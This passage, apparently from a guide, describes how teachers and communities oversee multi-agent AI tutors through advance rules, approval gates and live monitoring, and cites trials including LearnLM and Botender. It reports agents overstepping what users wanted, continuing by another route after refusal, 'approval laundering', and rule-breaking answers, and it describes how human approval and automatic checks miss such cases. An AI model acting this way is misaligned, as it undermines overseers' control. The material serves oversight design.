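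The class continues after this pause if nobody responds, whereas an approval gate would hold it until someone approved. A human teacher who could object only during this pause would be on the loop. To put her in the loop, the developers would have to add an approval gate between an agent's draft and the conversation.

Her other connections would be fairly easy to add:

- Teachers already prepare the slides and scripts. The prompts that define each role, and the list of actions open to each agent, would give her further ways to set rules.
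- Her live view would need to show the manager agent's choices, which students do not see.
- The stop control would belong in the session controller, the software around the manager agent, where it could prevent the next choice when the waiting time ends.
- SimClass already records what students do. The log would also need drafts and the teacher's own actions.

One exchange in the paper shows why a human teacher should be able to see the conversation. A student wrote that they knew nothing and were useless. The assistant agent encouraged the student to keep trying, and Class Clown compared the student to smart-home assistants, which also started with little knowledge. Zhang and colleagues present these replies as emotional support, and they may have been all the student needed. But a teacher would want to know about the student's message, and the design described in the paper has no step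 for alerting one.

For the trial, Zhang and colleagues recruited more than 400 university students for two online courses, one on AI and one on how to study at university. Only 118 students, less than 30 per cent, completed every chapter. The average final exam score in the AI course was 65 per cent. Students who wrote more, and at greater length, tended to score higher on the quizzes (a correlation of about 0.33), although this could simply mean that keen students write more.

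Another 48 students tried versions of the first chapter with some parts removed. Without the classmate agents, students' messages were 26.5 per cent shorter in the AI course and 45.2 per cent shorter in the study-skills course. The classmates therefore seem to get students to write more. None of the comparisons included a human teacher, so the trial cannot show what a teacher would have caught.

The 77 students who finished the AI course each had their own class with six visible agents. A teacher supervising all the classes at once would have 462 agents to supervise.

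### What MAIC gives human instructors

The same group at Tsinghua University built MAIC, a larger platform with the same kind of class. In *From MOOC to MAIC*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested it for more than three months with over 500 students in the same two courses. Human instructors have most of their influence before the class begins. They upload slides, from which the system generates descriptions, lecture scripts and questions, and they have to check and adjust all of these. They can also choose an agent's voice and teaching style and give it extra course material.

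These checks are necessary even when scripts are rated highly. Raters gave MAIC's scripts 4.00 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.86 for scripts by human instructors. But they judged tone, clarity, supportiveness and how well the script matched the slides, so a clear, friendly script that taught the wrong rule for average speed could score well on all four.

Yu and colleagues say that educators can step in during the class and guide the agents' decisions when necessary, but do not explain how. They describe the students' control in more detail, reporting that about 11 per cent of what students did in class was managing the agents or the pace, for example by asking to return to the previous slide. *Student-AI Interaction in an LLM-Empowered Learning Environment* (2025) describes a similar division of work: human teachers and assistants help to design the course, and an AI assistant keeps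 order in class.

After class, students and educators can report errors, and subject experts and teaching assistants regularly review the generated content. Yu and colleagues also had teachers and teaching assistants mark what they would have chosen for 500 of the manager agent's decisions. The researchers call the agreement between these answers and the agent's choices "below optimal levels". A wrong choice can matter for safety, because they think the teacher agent may handle safety-related cases worse than the assistant agent. Students did not rate a version with less accurate choices significantly lower, so a school cannot count on them to notice the problem.

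### The case for active moderation

When people only check scripts before a lesson and review errors after it, the agents run the lesson itself unsupervised. Hu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that systems of this kind need "active dynamic moderation" in addition to passive oversight. They argue that agents built on language models are inherently unpredictable, and that uncertainty in one agent's output can compound as others use it. Moderation should therefore help keep communication between agents coherent while the system runs.

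In room 3, for example, the peer agent and the note-taking agent would have had nothing to copy if the teacher had held back the tutor agent's first explanation. *Stop Reducing Responsibility in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems to Local Alignment* (2025) similarly argues that people and AI should oversee the whole system together, from design to maintenance.

Both are position papers, and neither shows whether a teacher who intervenes more often catches more errors. Active moderation also uses up attention, the scarcest resource in the six rooms. The argument for it is strongest where other agents will reuse a message. If the teacher can hold only a few messages per lesson, she should start with new entries in the shared notes, because the tutor agent will teach from them next time.

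## Setting the agents' rules before they run

Before a session, the supervisor states the goal, gives each agent a role and limits, lists forbidden actions and decides when an agent must ask a person. She then tries the rules on sample cases. She can take her time over this, which she can't do during a lesson with 18 agents to follow.

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers about how they oversee coding agents. They found four forms of oversight, two of which take place before the agent starts. In "a priori control", the developer sets the agent's limits, for example with a list of things it may never delete. In "co-planning", the developer and the agent draft a plan together and split the job into small parts that are easy to check.

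The developers rarely watched the agent while it ran, and talked most about reviewing its output afterwards. The interviews therefore show that oversight begins early, but not that most of it happens then. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, so habits elsewhere may differ.

Deny lists and small tasks should carry over well to classrooms and communities. Advance rules matter more in a classroom than in software development, because students read a bad explanation as soon as the tutor agent posts it, while a developer can throw away bad code before anyone uses it. The rules are also harder to write for a classroom, because the teacher cannot know what 30 students will ask. In a community, members may not agree on what the agent is for.

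Several of the developers assumed the agent had done what its plan said, and checked the plan instead of the work. A teacher would make the same mistake if she read her rules, found them sensible and assumed the agents were following them.

### What to decide before a lesson

For a lesson on average speed in the six rooms, the teacher could make these decisions:

- The goal, including how an agent can tell that a student has finished. "Help with average speed" has no end point. "The student solves one return-trip problem and explains why the mean of the two speeds is wrong" has one.
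- Each agent's role and limits. The tutor agent gives hints, the peer agent practises and the note-taking agent keeps the summary. The limits cover how often each agent posts and which files it can change.
- Forbidden actions. These should name something that a person could see happen, such as deleting a student's entry from the notes. "Do not be unhelpful" is too vague to check. Where possible, the software should make the action impossible.
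- When an agent must ask a person. "Ask if you are unsure" is a weak rule, because an agent can be wrong without showing any doubt. One of the developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that his agent was wrong about its reasons 10 per cent of the time and still sounded very confident. Better triggers are events, such as two agents posting different results or a student staying stuck after three hints.
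- The sample cases. They should include awkward messages as well as ordinary questions, and the teacher should decide what a good reply looks like before she sees the agents' replies.

The developers found it hard to judge how much detail an agent's rules need. An agent may fill gaps in the rules differently each time, where a person would use common sense. The teacher can expect gaps in her first version and will revise it after reading the logs of real lessons.

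### How closely AI follows teachers' prompts

The best evidence from real lessons comes from Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Teacher-Authored Prompts for Configuring Student-AI Dialogue*. They studied 16 teachers in Washington state who used a chat system with 878 middle and high school students between April and June 2025. Each teacher wrote a hidden prompt for the AI and an opening message for the students. The students then chatted with the AI individually, producing 1,479 conversations across 39 classrooms.

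The teachers' prompts were mostly detailed, and 64 per cent set a clear end point. Only about 30 per cent contained any restrictions, and just 5 per cent included an instruction to let students try a problem before the AI helped. The platform's own instructions already discouraged direct answers, which may be why many teachers did not add a rule.

Liu and colleagues had a language model classify the conversations. A researcher checked 50 of them and agreed with the model on 87 per cent of the most important judgements. By this count, 71.0 per cent of conversations stayed fully on track, 28.3 per cent did so partly and 0.5 per cent went well off track, with 0.2 per cent unclear. These figures describe whole conversations, so they do not measure how often the AI obeyed its prompt. The most common deviations were things that students did:

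- looking for a shortcut or an answer (15.1 per cent of all conversations)
- talking about something else (13.1 per cent)
- entering text that looked copied and pasted (6.9 per cent)

Students could also stay on topic without thinking much. For example, a student could spend a whole lesson on average speed and only repeat the formula. The researchers rated each conversation on a four-level scale that runs from recalling facts to extended reasoning across several sources. In 37.7 per cent of conversations, the student stayed below the level the teacher had aimed for, and this rose to 46.0 per cent when the teacher aimed for the third level, strategic thinking. The shortfall was 0.22 levels smaller on average when the prompt had a clear end point.

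The rule "no direct answers" made a larger difference. The AI gave a final answer in 7.7 per cent of conversations with the rule and 16.2 per cent without it. If the six rooms followed the same pattern and each student had one conversation, about two of the 30 students would get a final answer with the rule, compared with about five without it. The rule may account for only part of the difference, because teachers chose whether to include it and those who did may have differed in other ways. When the AI did give an answer, it was usually after a long attempt to help, which some teachers would accept.

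The AI also broke the rule more often when students asked outright for an answer, giving one in 26.1 per cent of those conversations compared with 12.5 per cent of the others. Teachers reported that when an AI only asked questions, some students became frustrated and gave up if a reply contained no step they could act on. A ban on answers therefore needs a second rule about what the AI should offer instead, such as the first line of the working.

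### What teachers overlook

In *Will It Teach as Intended?*, Riahi, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 27 middle school teachers about an hour to set up and test a chatbot. The main settings were two text boxes, one for the chatbot's purpose and one for its rules. In the rules box, 24 teachers described how the chatbot should teach, but only 14 set limits such as refusing off-topic questions, and only two specified the length or layout of its replies.

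Some teachers did not understand the settings. One said she had no idea what the sliders for traits such as "assertiveness" were supposed to do. Others learned by testing. One asked a water-cycle chatbot an unrelated question and saw it refuse, as intended. Another gave two language models the same rule against giving answers, and only one followed it. This is one more reason to retest after changing models.

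The researchers then used a language model to grade how well the replies matched each teacher's settings, after checking its grades on a sample.

| What the reply had to match | Chatbots that passed, out of 27 |
|---|---|
| The user's question | 24 |
| The character and tone | 22 |
| The rules | 19 |
| The purpose | 16 |

A chatbot could thus answer the question in the right tone and still break the rules. The pass mark for rules was also generous, because a reply passed if it followed most of them. The low score for purpose is harder to interpret, because a single good hint can hardly fulfil the whole purpose of a science tutor and the grading may have been too strict. The messages also came from teachers in a workshop, and students would probably test the chatbots harder.

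Neither Liu and colleagues nor Riahi and colleagues tested a rule about when the AI must ask a person. Both studied a single AI in each chat, so their results don't cover conflicts between different agents' rules.

### One rule for three agents

Suppose the teacher wants the agents in room 3 to "help, but not give the answer". She first gives each agent a rule that fits its job, then tests the rules on the return-trip problem, where the answer is 48 km/h.

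| Agent | First rule | What happens in the trial | Revised rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor agent | Give hints, but never state the answer | A student asks "is it 48?" and the agent refuses to say | Give one hint at a time, and tell a student privately whether her own answer is right |
| Peer agent | Try the exercises and show all your working | It posts a full solution that ends in 48 km/h | Work out only the first step of an open exercise, then ask the students what comes next |
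| Note-taking agent | Record every method and result | It copies the peer agent's solution into the shared notes | Leave an exercise out of the notes until it closes |

The tutor agent's rule conflicts with the rules of the other two. The tutor agent withholds the answer, the peer agent publishes it and the note-taking agent saves it for everyone. All three follow their own rules, and the students still get the answer. If the teacher tested only the tutor agent, she would see it give good hints and find nothing wrong.

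The first rules would do more damage if the peer agent got the problem wrong. If it posted 50 km/h, that answer could go into the notes unchallenged, because the tutor agent is not allowed to state the right answer and no rule requires it to object to a wrong one. The teacher should add a rule requiring the tutor agent to say when a posted result is wrong and to hint at where to look for the mistake.

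The revised rules depend on what counts as an open exercise. The teacher could decide that an exercise stays open until all five students have posted an attempt or she closes it herself. The software should track which exercises are open and tell all three agents, since they might otherwise disagree. It could also block changes to the notes about an open exercise, which is safer than relying on the note-taking agent to follow its prompt.

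She also has to decide whether the peer agent may solve a similar problem in full, such as one with speeds of 30 and 70 km/h. That would reveal the method, which she wants the students to find, even though it would not reveal 48. If the goal were only to practise a method they already know, a full example would be fine.

The second trial should test the whole room and include attempts to get around the rules. A tester could write "just tell me" to the tutor agent, ask the peer agent "what did you get?" and then ask for the notes. If a student is still stuck after three hints, the tutor agent should ask the teacher whether to show the solution.

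### How a community writes rules with Botender

A teacher can settle such questions alone, but a community may want its members to decide. In *Botender*, Kuo, Seering and colleagues (2026) built a system for this on Discord, where communities run their own chat servers. Members write tasks for a shared bot in plain language. Each task has a trigger (when the bot should act) and an action (what it should do). A coordinating agent compares each new message with the triggers and passes it to the agent for the matching task.

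A change to the bot goes through these steps:

1. A member proposes the change on Botender's website, usually with a first draft of the trigger and action. Botender opens a discussion thread for it on Discord.
2. Botender generates test cases, each with an invented message and the bot's actual reply. A language model searches the draft for wording that is ambiguous, too narrow or likely to harm the community, and writes messages that expose the problem. Another step picks the five cases most likely to start a discussion.
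3. Members give the replies a thumbs up or down. A split vote shows that they want different things from the bot, even if they all liked the wording of the rule.
4. Anyone in the group can edit the draft. Before saving, the editor must run the test again and vote on at least one case. Botender also reruns the saved cases, so the editor can see whether the new wording has spoiled a reply that was good before.
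5. Members vote on whether to put the change into use. By default it needs three votes in favour, and each voter must first have judged at least one saved case.

Suppose a study group proposes that its bot "give hints when someone asks for homework help". A useful test case would be a student who posts a finished solution and asks if it is correct. Some members may want the bot to answer, while others may want it to give a hint instead. They might not have noticed this disagreement from the wording alone.

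Kuo and colleagues first tested the generated cases with 90 people who had experience of online communities. Each person read one bot's instructions and compared five of Botender's cases with five ordinary test cases, without knowing which were which. Most thought Botender's set revealed more problems with the instructions. Ratings of individual cases differed less, with Botender's cases averaging 4.1 for revealing ways to improve the instructions and the ordinary ones averaging 3.5.

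The researchers then gave the system to 31 people on six Discord servers for five days. The groups made 137 proposals, saved 800 test cases and put 69 tasks into use. Participants said that 59 per cent of their edits responded to specific cases and 37 per cent to general issues. In one group, members hesitated to approve a joke "gaslighting" bot after seeing how its replies dismissed people's feelings. Thirty of the 31 participants wanted to keep using Botender.

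These results show that people can write rules this way and like doing it. But the researchers paid each participant $100 and required daily work on proposals, so it's unclear how many people would do it without the pay and the requirement. The researchers asked participants what they thought of the bots but did not measure how often the bots followed the rules in live chats.

Botender's more serious gap for a group of agents is that its test cases do not check for conflicts between tasks, which one participant asked for. Botender could show that "never state the answer" is ambiguous, but it is not designed to reveal that the peer agent's rule undoes the tutor agent's. A supervisor would have to write test cases for such conflicts herself.

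### What a prompt cannot replace

In *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) object to pasting a community's rules into a prompt and letting a language model judge members' posts. They argue that a prompt doesn't guarantee the model will follow the rules, partly because its developer can override the community's instructions with its own. Members can also word messages so that the model ignores the rules.

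Neumann and colleagues' larger objection is that moderation involves more than applying written rules. Moderators learn how the community's norms are changing by discussing difficult cases. If a model takes over, they lose that knowledge and may start to word the rules for the model instead of the members. Some may keep the prompt secret so that nobody can exploit it. A member who thinks a decision is wrong also needs somebody to appeal to, and a model cannot take responsibility. Neumann and colleagues conclude that AI should only assist people's decisions.

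Their paper is a short argument with no data of its own, but the teacher studies support its point about guarantees. The AI gave answers in 7.7 per cent of conversations where teachers had forbidden it to, and 8 of 27 chatbots failed to follow their rules.

Botender partly addresses the larger objection, because members discuss each rule, vote on it and can read its full history. But they don't deliberate about each use of a rule. If the bot wrongly rebukes a member, she can propose new wording for the rule, but Botender gives her no way to appeal the reply. Participation can also be low. On the largest server in the trial, six of 429 members took part, and three votes were enough to change the bot for everyone. A community could require more votes and let the moderator switch off a harmful task immediately while members discuss it.

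The rules in the six rooms restrict agents, so muting the peer agent for posting too much does not require an appeal process. The objection does apply when an agent's rule decides something for a student, such as when the tutor agent refuses a fourth hint. The student should then be able to appeal to the teacher. The system in Washington let students call their teacher into the chat by typing "@". The teacher should also post the rules where students can read them, so they can check whether the agent applied them correctly.

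## Approving messages before people receive them

Rules written before a lesson don't cover every case, and agents sometimes break the rules. Requiring the teacher's approval before messages are sent gives her another chance to stop a bad one, but it takes up her time and makes students wait for answers.

### What the reviewer does at the gate

Suppose the tutor agent in room 3 drafts a message saying that the average speed for the return trip is 50 km/h. The teacher deals with the draft in these steps:

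1. Read. She starts with the student's question, because "the average speed is 50 km/h" looks fine until she sees that the two halves of the trip took different times.
2. Approve, if she would be happy to send the draft as her own message.
3. Edit, if part of the draft is good. She could delete the answer and keep a hint about how long each half took.
4. Replace, if the draft rests on a wrong idea. She writes a new message, or simply rejects the draft if the student needs no reply.
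5. Record why, by picking from a short list such as "wrong fact", "pace", "tone" or "student at risk". If she picks "pace" a dozen times in a week, the tutor agent's rules probably need changing.

The tutor agent also has to receive the corrected version. If its memory still contains 50 km/h, its next draft will build on that figure. It also needs to know why she rejected a draft. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, describes one person who refused an agent's requests several times and then saw it continue another way. A tutor agent could similarly reword the same false rule and resubmit it.

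The software must send exactly the text the teacher approved. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research on "approval laundering", in which the action a user approves differs from the one the system carries out.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that an approval screen show a plain summary of the action, a colour showing how hard the action is to undo, and buttons to approve, reject or modify it. The screen should also explain the agent's reasons and what happens if nobody responds. A chat message is short enough to show in full, so the teacher needs the student's question beside it more than she needs a summary.

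A gate is worth its cost when faults are fairly common, the reviewer can recognise them and a later correction would not undo the harm. If a share p of drafts has a serious fault, the reviewer catches a share q of those faults and each draft takes t seconds to review, then each fault she catches costs

t / (pq)

seconds of her time. At 20 seconds a draft, with faults in 1 per cent of drafts and a reviewer who catches half of them, that is 4,000 seconds, or about 67 minutes. If 10 per cent of drafts have faults, it is less than seven minutes. An hour may be a fair price for keeping a false rule out of the shared notes, but not for removing a clumsy joke that the moderator could delete afterwards.

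### The LearnLM trial

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports the fullest test in schools of approving messages before students receive them. Eedi runs an online maths platform, and LearnLM is a Google model tuned for teaching. The trial ran for seven weeks in May and June 2025, with 165 students aged 13 to 15 in five UK secondary schools.

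When a student got the first question of a short unit wrong, the platform offered help. The researchers randomly assigned 91 students to a pre-written hint and 74 to a chat with a tutor. For each chat, the platform chose at random whether a human tutor worked alone or supervised LearnLM. The 17 tutors, all qualified teachers, did both jobs. In supervised chats, LearnLM drafted every message, and the tutor revised it until she would have been happy to send it herself.

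LearnLM produced 3,617 drafts. The tutors approved 74.4 per cent of them unchanged, or 76.4 per cent counting those with edits of only one or two characters. Most of these small edits removed or changed an emoji, but one corrected a mathematical error by changing a 2 to a 3 in a message about the highest common factor of 6 and 9.

The tutors changed the other 926 drafts, counting the tiny edits, for three main reasons:

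- Pacing (44.3 per cent of edits). LearnLM often kept asking questions after a student had found the answer. Its prompt let it either return such a student to the lesson or "dig deeper", and the tutors often preferred to let the student move on.
- Factual or contextual clarity (33.6 per cent). In one chat about a graph, LearnLM asked what subtracting 0 from 20 meant, and the tutor asked how many students were in the class instead.
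- Tone or persona (19.5 per cent). Tutors made messages more personal and removed emojis that seemed fake.

Most edits were more than cosmetic. The median edit changed 59 characters, and about 82 per cent changed more than ten. Tutors changed more than ten characters in roughly one draft in five.

After the trial, tutors and researchers searched the 926 drafts that tutors had changed for harmful or false content. They found nothing harmful and five factual errors, which the team reports as 0.1 per cent of all drafts. Besides the error about the highest common factor, LearnLM had inserted a Chinese word into an English sentence, and in three drafts it had misstated the student's answer or a detail of the exercise. Five is a minimum, because nobody rechecked the 2,691 drafts that tutors had approved, which may include errors they overlooked.

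LearnLM's task may also have been easier than that of the tutor agent in room 3, because LearnLM's prompt contained the question, the student's wrong answer, the likely misconception and an explanation of the correct answer.

If each draft took 20 seconds to review, the tutors spent about 20 hours reviewing, or four hours for each known factual error and 78 seconds for each draft they changed. The case for this review therefore depends largely on the value of the changes to pacing, clarity and tone.

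### What the students learned

The team measured learning by students' next answers on the platform. The table gives estimated success rates, adjusted for students' earlier performance. The ranges in brackets are 95 per cent credible intervals, which have a 95 per cent probability of containing the true value under the team's statistical model.

| What the student got right | Pre-written hint | Human tutor alone | Supervised LearnLM | LearnLM minus human tutor |
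|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same question, on a second try | 65.4% (63.8 to 66.9) | 91.2% (88.5 to 93.6) | 93.0% (90.4 to 95.3) | +1.8 points (−1.7 to +5.4) |
| Any later question in the unit | 86.8% (85.7 to 88.0) | 94.9% (92.6 to 96.8) | 95.4% (93.1 to 97.1) | +0.4 points (−2.5 to +3.3) |
| The first question of the next unit | 56.2% (54.2 to 58.2) | 60.7% (55.8 to 65.4) | 66.2% (61.1 to 71.2) | +5.5 points (−1.4 to +12.4) |

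Both kinds of chat were clearly better than the hints at helping students correct mistakes within a unit. The comparison between LearnLM and human tutors is less certain, because all three intervals for the difference include zero. The largest difference is in transfer to the next unit, where the team puts the probability that supervised LearnLM did better at 93.6 per cent, which is encouraging but not conclusive. Transfer here means success on the same day, so the result doesn't show how much students remembered a month later.

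The trial cannot show what the supervisors contributed, because no group used LearnLM without a qualified teacher supervising it. Alone, LearnLM might have done just as well, or students might have quit because it kept asking questions. The 926 edits show what tutors thought was wrong with the drafts, but nobody measured whether students learned more as a result.

The design limits the comparison in other ways. Some tutors said they had picked up better questions from LearnLM. If they used these when working alone, the real difference could be larger than the measured one. LearnLM was also instructed not to reveal that it was a bot, although students knew from the consent process that tutors might use AI. Students who know that an AI wrote a message may respond differently.

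Each chat also involved only one AI tutor and one student. No other agent could copy a mistake or save it in notes, so the trial provides no evidence on how well an approval gate stops errors from spreading between agents.

### How long messages wait

The delay at a gate depends on how fast messages arrive. Suppose they arrive at random times and one teacher reviews them in order. She takes 20 seconds on average, with many quick decisions and a few long ones, so she can review three a minute. In the standard model of such a queue, the mean delay from draft to decision is

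W = 1 / (μ − λ)

minutes, where μ is the number of messages she can review in a minute and λ is the number that arrive. The delay includes the time she spends on the message itself.

| Messages a minute | Mean delay | Share that take longer than 2 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 seconds | 2% |
| 2 | 1 minute | 14% |
| 2.7 | 3 minutes 20 seconds | 55% |
| 6 | grows without limit | nearly all, after the first few minutes |

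Going from 2 to 2.7 messages a minute adds only about a third to the teacher's work but more than triples the delay. At 2.7 she is busy 90 per cent of the time, so she has little chance to catch up after a burst.

If each of the six rooms produces one message a minute, six drafts arrive every minute and the teacher reviews three. After ten minutes, about 30 drafts are waiting, and a new one will take another ten minutes to reach a student. By the end of a 40-minute lesson, the backlog is about 120 drafts. Two teachers could review six drafts a minute, but with no spare capacity the queue would still grow, so keeping up would take three teachers.

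The gate in the earlier pseudocode drops a draft after 120 seconds, which would keep the backlog from growing forever. But one teacher could still review only half of the drafts, so students would see "Your teacher will come back to this" at least half the time.

Twenty seconds per draft may be too pessimistic for short messages. After their trial, the LearnLM Team had six tutors play students and open new chats until six other tutors could not keep up. Tutors working alone managed an average of 2.3 chats at once, and those supervising LearnLM managed 3.5. Supervised chats took longer (5.1 minutes instead of 3.9), but supervising tutors could still complete an estimated 41 an hour, compared with 35 for tutors working alone. A typical chat had about eight turns, so at their limit the supervising tutors reviewed at most 5.5 drafts a minute, or one every 11 seconds, which is still too slow for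 one teacher to keep up with six rooms.

### Holding only risky messages

Selective gating holds some messages and lets the rest through at once. If the teacher of the six rooms holds one message in three, she receives two a minute and the mean delay is a minute. Holding one in ten reduces the delay to about 25 seconds, only slightly more than her reading time. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, built a filter of roughly this kind for coding agents. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, a small model approved routine actions about 90 per cent of the time, and anything sensitive went to a person.

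The drawback is that nobody reviews what the filter lets through. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an automatic check missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which the company's coding agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In the missed cases, the check usually flagged the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared reviewing every action with reviewing only some. In the study, 113 people supervised an assistant agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading the user's bank transactions, went beyond the task. One group decided whether to allow each action, and a second decided only on the ten that a model had picked out. A third group set rules in advance by choosing "allow", "ask"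 or "never" for each of four types of action.

| | Approve every action | Model picks what to ask | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Unwanted actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The model sent all seven unwanted actions to people in the second group, but they still blocked no more of them than the group that saw every action. Having fewer requests saved people some time but did not make them more careful. The third group did worst, mainly because people chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about. The study doesn't isolate the cause, and some of that group joined after the random assignment had ended. Still, a teacher who knows that no agent should post a full solution would do better to forbid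 it than to decide each time.

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tests selective gating in a medical system with several agents. One agent interviews the patient, another removes any individual medical advice from the interviewer's messages, and a third writes up the case. The interview runs without a physician, but a physician must approve the diagnosis and treatment plan before the patient receives them. In 60 simulated cases with actors as patients, physicians accepted the message to the patient 93.3 per cent of the time, sometimes after editing it. They needed about 40 per cent less time than physicians in an earlier study had taken to conduct entire consultations by text.

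The physicians' edits did not measurably improve the quality of care. Independent raters judged that the edits made the diagnosis worse in 21.7 per cent of cases, though they may have judged the notes by different standards. The physicians did consistently correct details that the system had invented. Vedadi and colleagues measured how edits affected quality, which the LearnLM trial did not, and their result suggests that an edited draft is not necessarily a better one.

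A similar division could work in the six rooms. Ordinary hints and encouragement would go out at once, while the first explanation of a new method, full solutions and new entries in the notes would wait for approval. If only the notes were held, five students would already have read the false rule about average speed before it was caught, but the tutor agent would not teach from it in the next lesson.

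If even a short delay is too long, a school could send messages first and review them soon afterwards. In *Conversational Medical AI* (2024), a physician had to review each message from a medical chat agent within 15 minutes and could hide it from the patient. This kind of review, called human-on-the-loop rather than human-in-the-loop, suits only messages that would do little harm before they are reviewed.

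### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency to approve requests without reading them after seeing many routine ones. Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, which may ask for permission dozens of times a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approved 97 per cent of these requests. An earlier Anthropic article put the figure at 93 per cent.

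Most of the commands are probably safe, so a high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

Fatigue could explain the fall from 17 to 5 per cent, but it can't be the only reason testers approved the dangerous command, because about five in six did so even early on. The testers were not working on their own projects and may have cared less about the damage. The study also supported Anthropic's decision to replace these requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The software developer Simon Willison agrees that constantly asking people to click "OK" doesn't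 keep them safe, but points out that the check misses 11 per cent.

Reviewers also seem to approve more and comment less over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1 to 36.8 per cent. From the first tenth of their reviews to the last, the average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22 per cent. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient. More approvals would be justified if the agents' code had improved, which is possible because the researchers did not measure its quality directly. They consider habit the better explanation because the reviewers whose approval rates rose tended to be those who commented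 less.

Reviewers who tire of approving requests may eventually turn approval off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports about agents and files. In 80 of them, the agent had acted under automatic approval, which some users had switched on to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. Approval requests that showed a command without making its effect clear were a factor in 31 reports, including some of the 80.

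People check some requests more carefully than others. Claude Code users rejected 39 per cent of the agent's plans but only 3 per cent of its requests for single actions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that ask users to approve a plan instead of each step. A teacher could approve the tutor agent's explanation of average speed once, before it goes to all six rooms. She would still have to check some messages, since the agent may not keep to what she approved.

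### Whether a routine gate is oversight

A person who approves messages out of habit is not an overseer by Baum and Laux's definition. The Claude Code experiment suggests that people at many approval gates do this. If reviewers let through more than 86 per cent of clearly dangerous commands, the gate mostly records that someone approved them.

The LearnLM trial shows that routine approval need not end up this way. Over seven weeks, tutors changed a quarter of the drafts, and most of their edits went well beyond an emoji. The tutors were experienced teachers reading short messages about school maths, which are much easier to judge than a computer command. They had to be willing to send each message as their own, and they alternated between supervising and tutoring. They also often found something to change, whereas the testers at Anthropic had to find a single dangerous command among many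 routine ones.

The edits are still weaker evidence of safety than they seem, because a tutor can notice that a message is too long or too cheerful and miss a wrong number in it. Nobody checked the approved drafts for mistakes the tutors had missed. The team also did not report whether the tutors edited less over the weeks as they became more comfortable with AI. One tutor said she was disappointed to get a session without LearnLM's suggestions.

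On balance, the trial shows that routine approval can be a form of oversight, but not how many errors it catches. If the teacher had to approve hundreds of messages a day across the six rooms, and nearly all were fine, her work would be closer to Anthropic's experiment than to the trial. She should therefore hold only as many messages for approval as she can read properly. Yu, Jia and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and having a second person check long runs of approvals. If the teacher approves 60 drafts in a row without an edit, the drafts may all have been good, or she may have missed errors. Placing a few known errors among the next drafts would help show which is more likely.

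## Watching live conversations and stepping in

If the teacher holds only a few messages for approval, the rest reach students as soon as the agents post them. Live monitoring lets her correct a bad message within a minute or two, but only if she sees it.

### What the live view shows

To follow six rooms, the teacher needs a screen that has a card for each room and lets her open any chat in full. Each card should show the latest message, how long ago a student last wrote, the share of recent posts that came from agents, new entries in the shared notes and any alarm.

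| Signal | What may be wrong | What to do first |
|---|---|---|
| A student writes that she is worthless or wants to hurt herself | The student may be at risk | Contact her and call for help |
| A new rule or method appears in the notes | A mistake may be about to spread | Check the rule |
| Two agents give different results | At least one of them is wrong | Work out the answer |
| Agents wrote more than two-thirds of the last 20 posts | They may be crowding students out | See which students have gone quiet |
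| An agent gives three full solutions in a row | Students may be copying | Read what the students asked |
| A student finishes far sooner than planned | She may have copied, or the task was too easy | Ask her to explain her method |
| A group talks for ten minutes without deciding anything | It may be going in circles | Ask what the group wants to find out |
| Agents post many messages within seconds | They may be answering one another in a loop | Pause the room |

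These thresholds are only starting points, and the teacher should change any that produce too many false alarms.

Agreement among the agents should not reassure her. In room 3, all three agents used the same wrong rule for average speed, so an alarm for conflicting results would not have gone off. Only the new entry in the notes would have drawn her attention. Every few minutes she should also open a room where no alarm has gone off, because alarms cover only the faults somebody expected.

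### From a private instruction to removal

She can step in at five levels, starting with the mildest:

1. Send the agent a private instruction, such as "Stop giving final answers in this exercise." The students' conversation continues undisturbed, and the agent may be able to correct its own mistake. But a model can misread or ignore an instruction, so she has to check its next few messages. If the software has a setting that does the same thing, such as "hints only", the setting is more reliable.
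2. Speak in the room. This suits a mistake that students have already read, and it also helps a group that is stuck for reasons unrelated to the agents. The drawback is that students may stop talking to one another and wait for her.
3. Mute one agent. This works at once, whatever the model does, and suits a fault that clearly comes from one agent. The software should also stop a muted agent from changing the notes, or the fault can keep spreading out of sight.
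4. Pause the room, so that no agent can post or change a file. This is the best choice when several agents share the fault or she cannot tell where it began. Five students lose their help, so she should tell them why and give them a problem to work on. They should still be able to write to her and to one another.
5. Remove an agent, if the same fault returns after a correction or the agent has done something too dangerous to risk again. The room has to work without it. She should keep its messages and settings, because she will need them to find out what went wrong.

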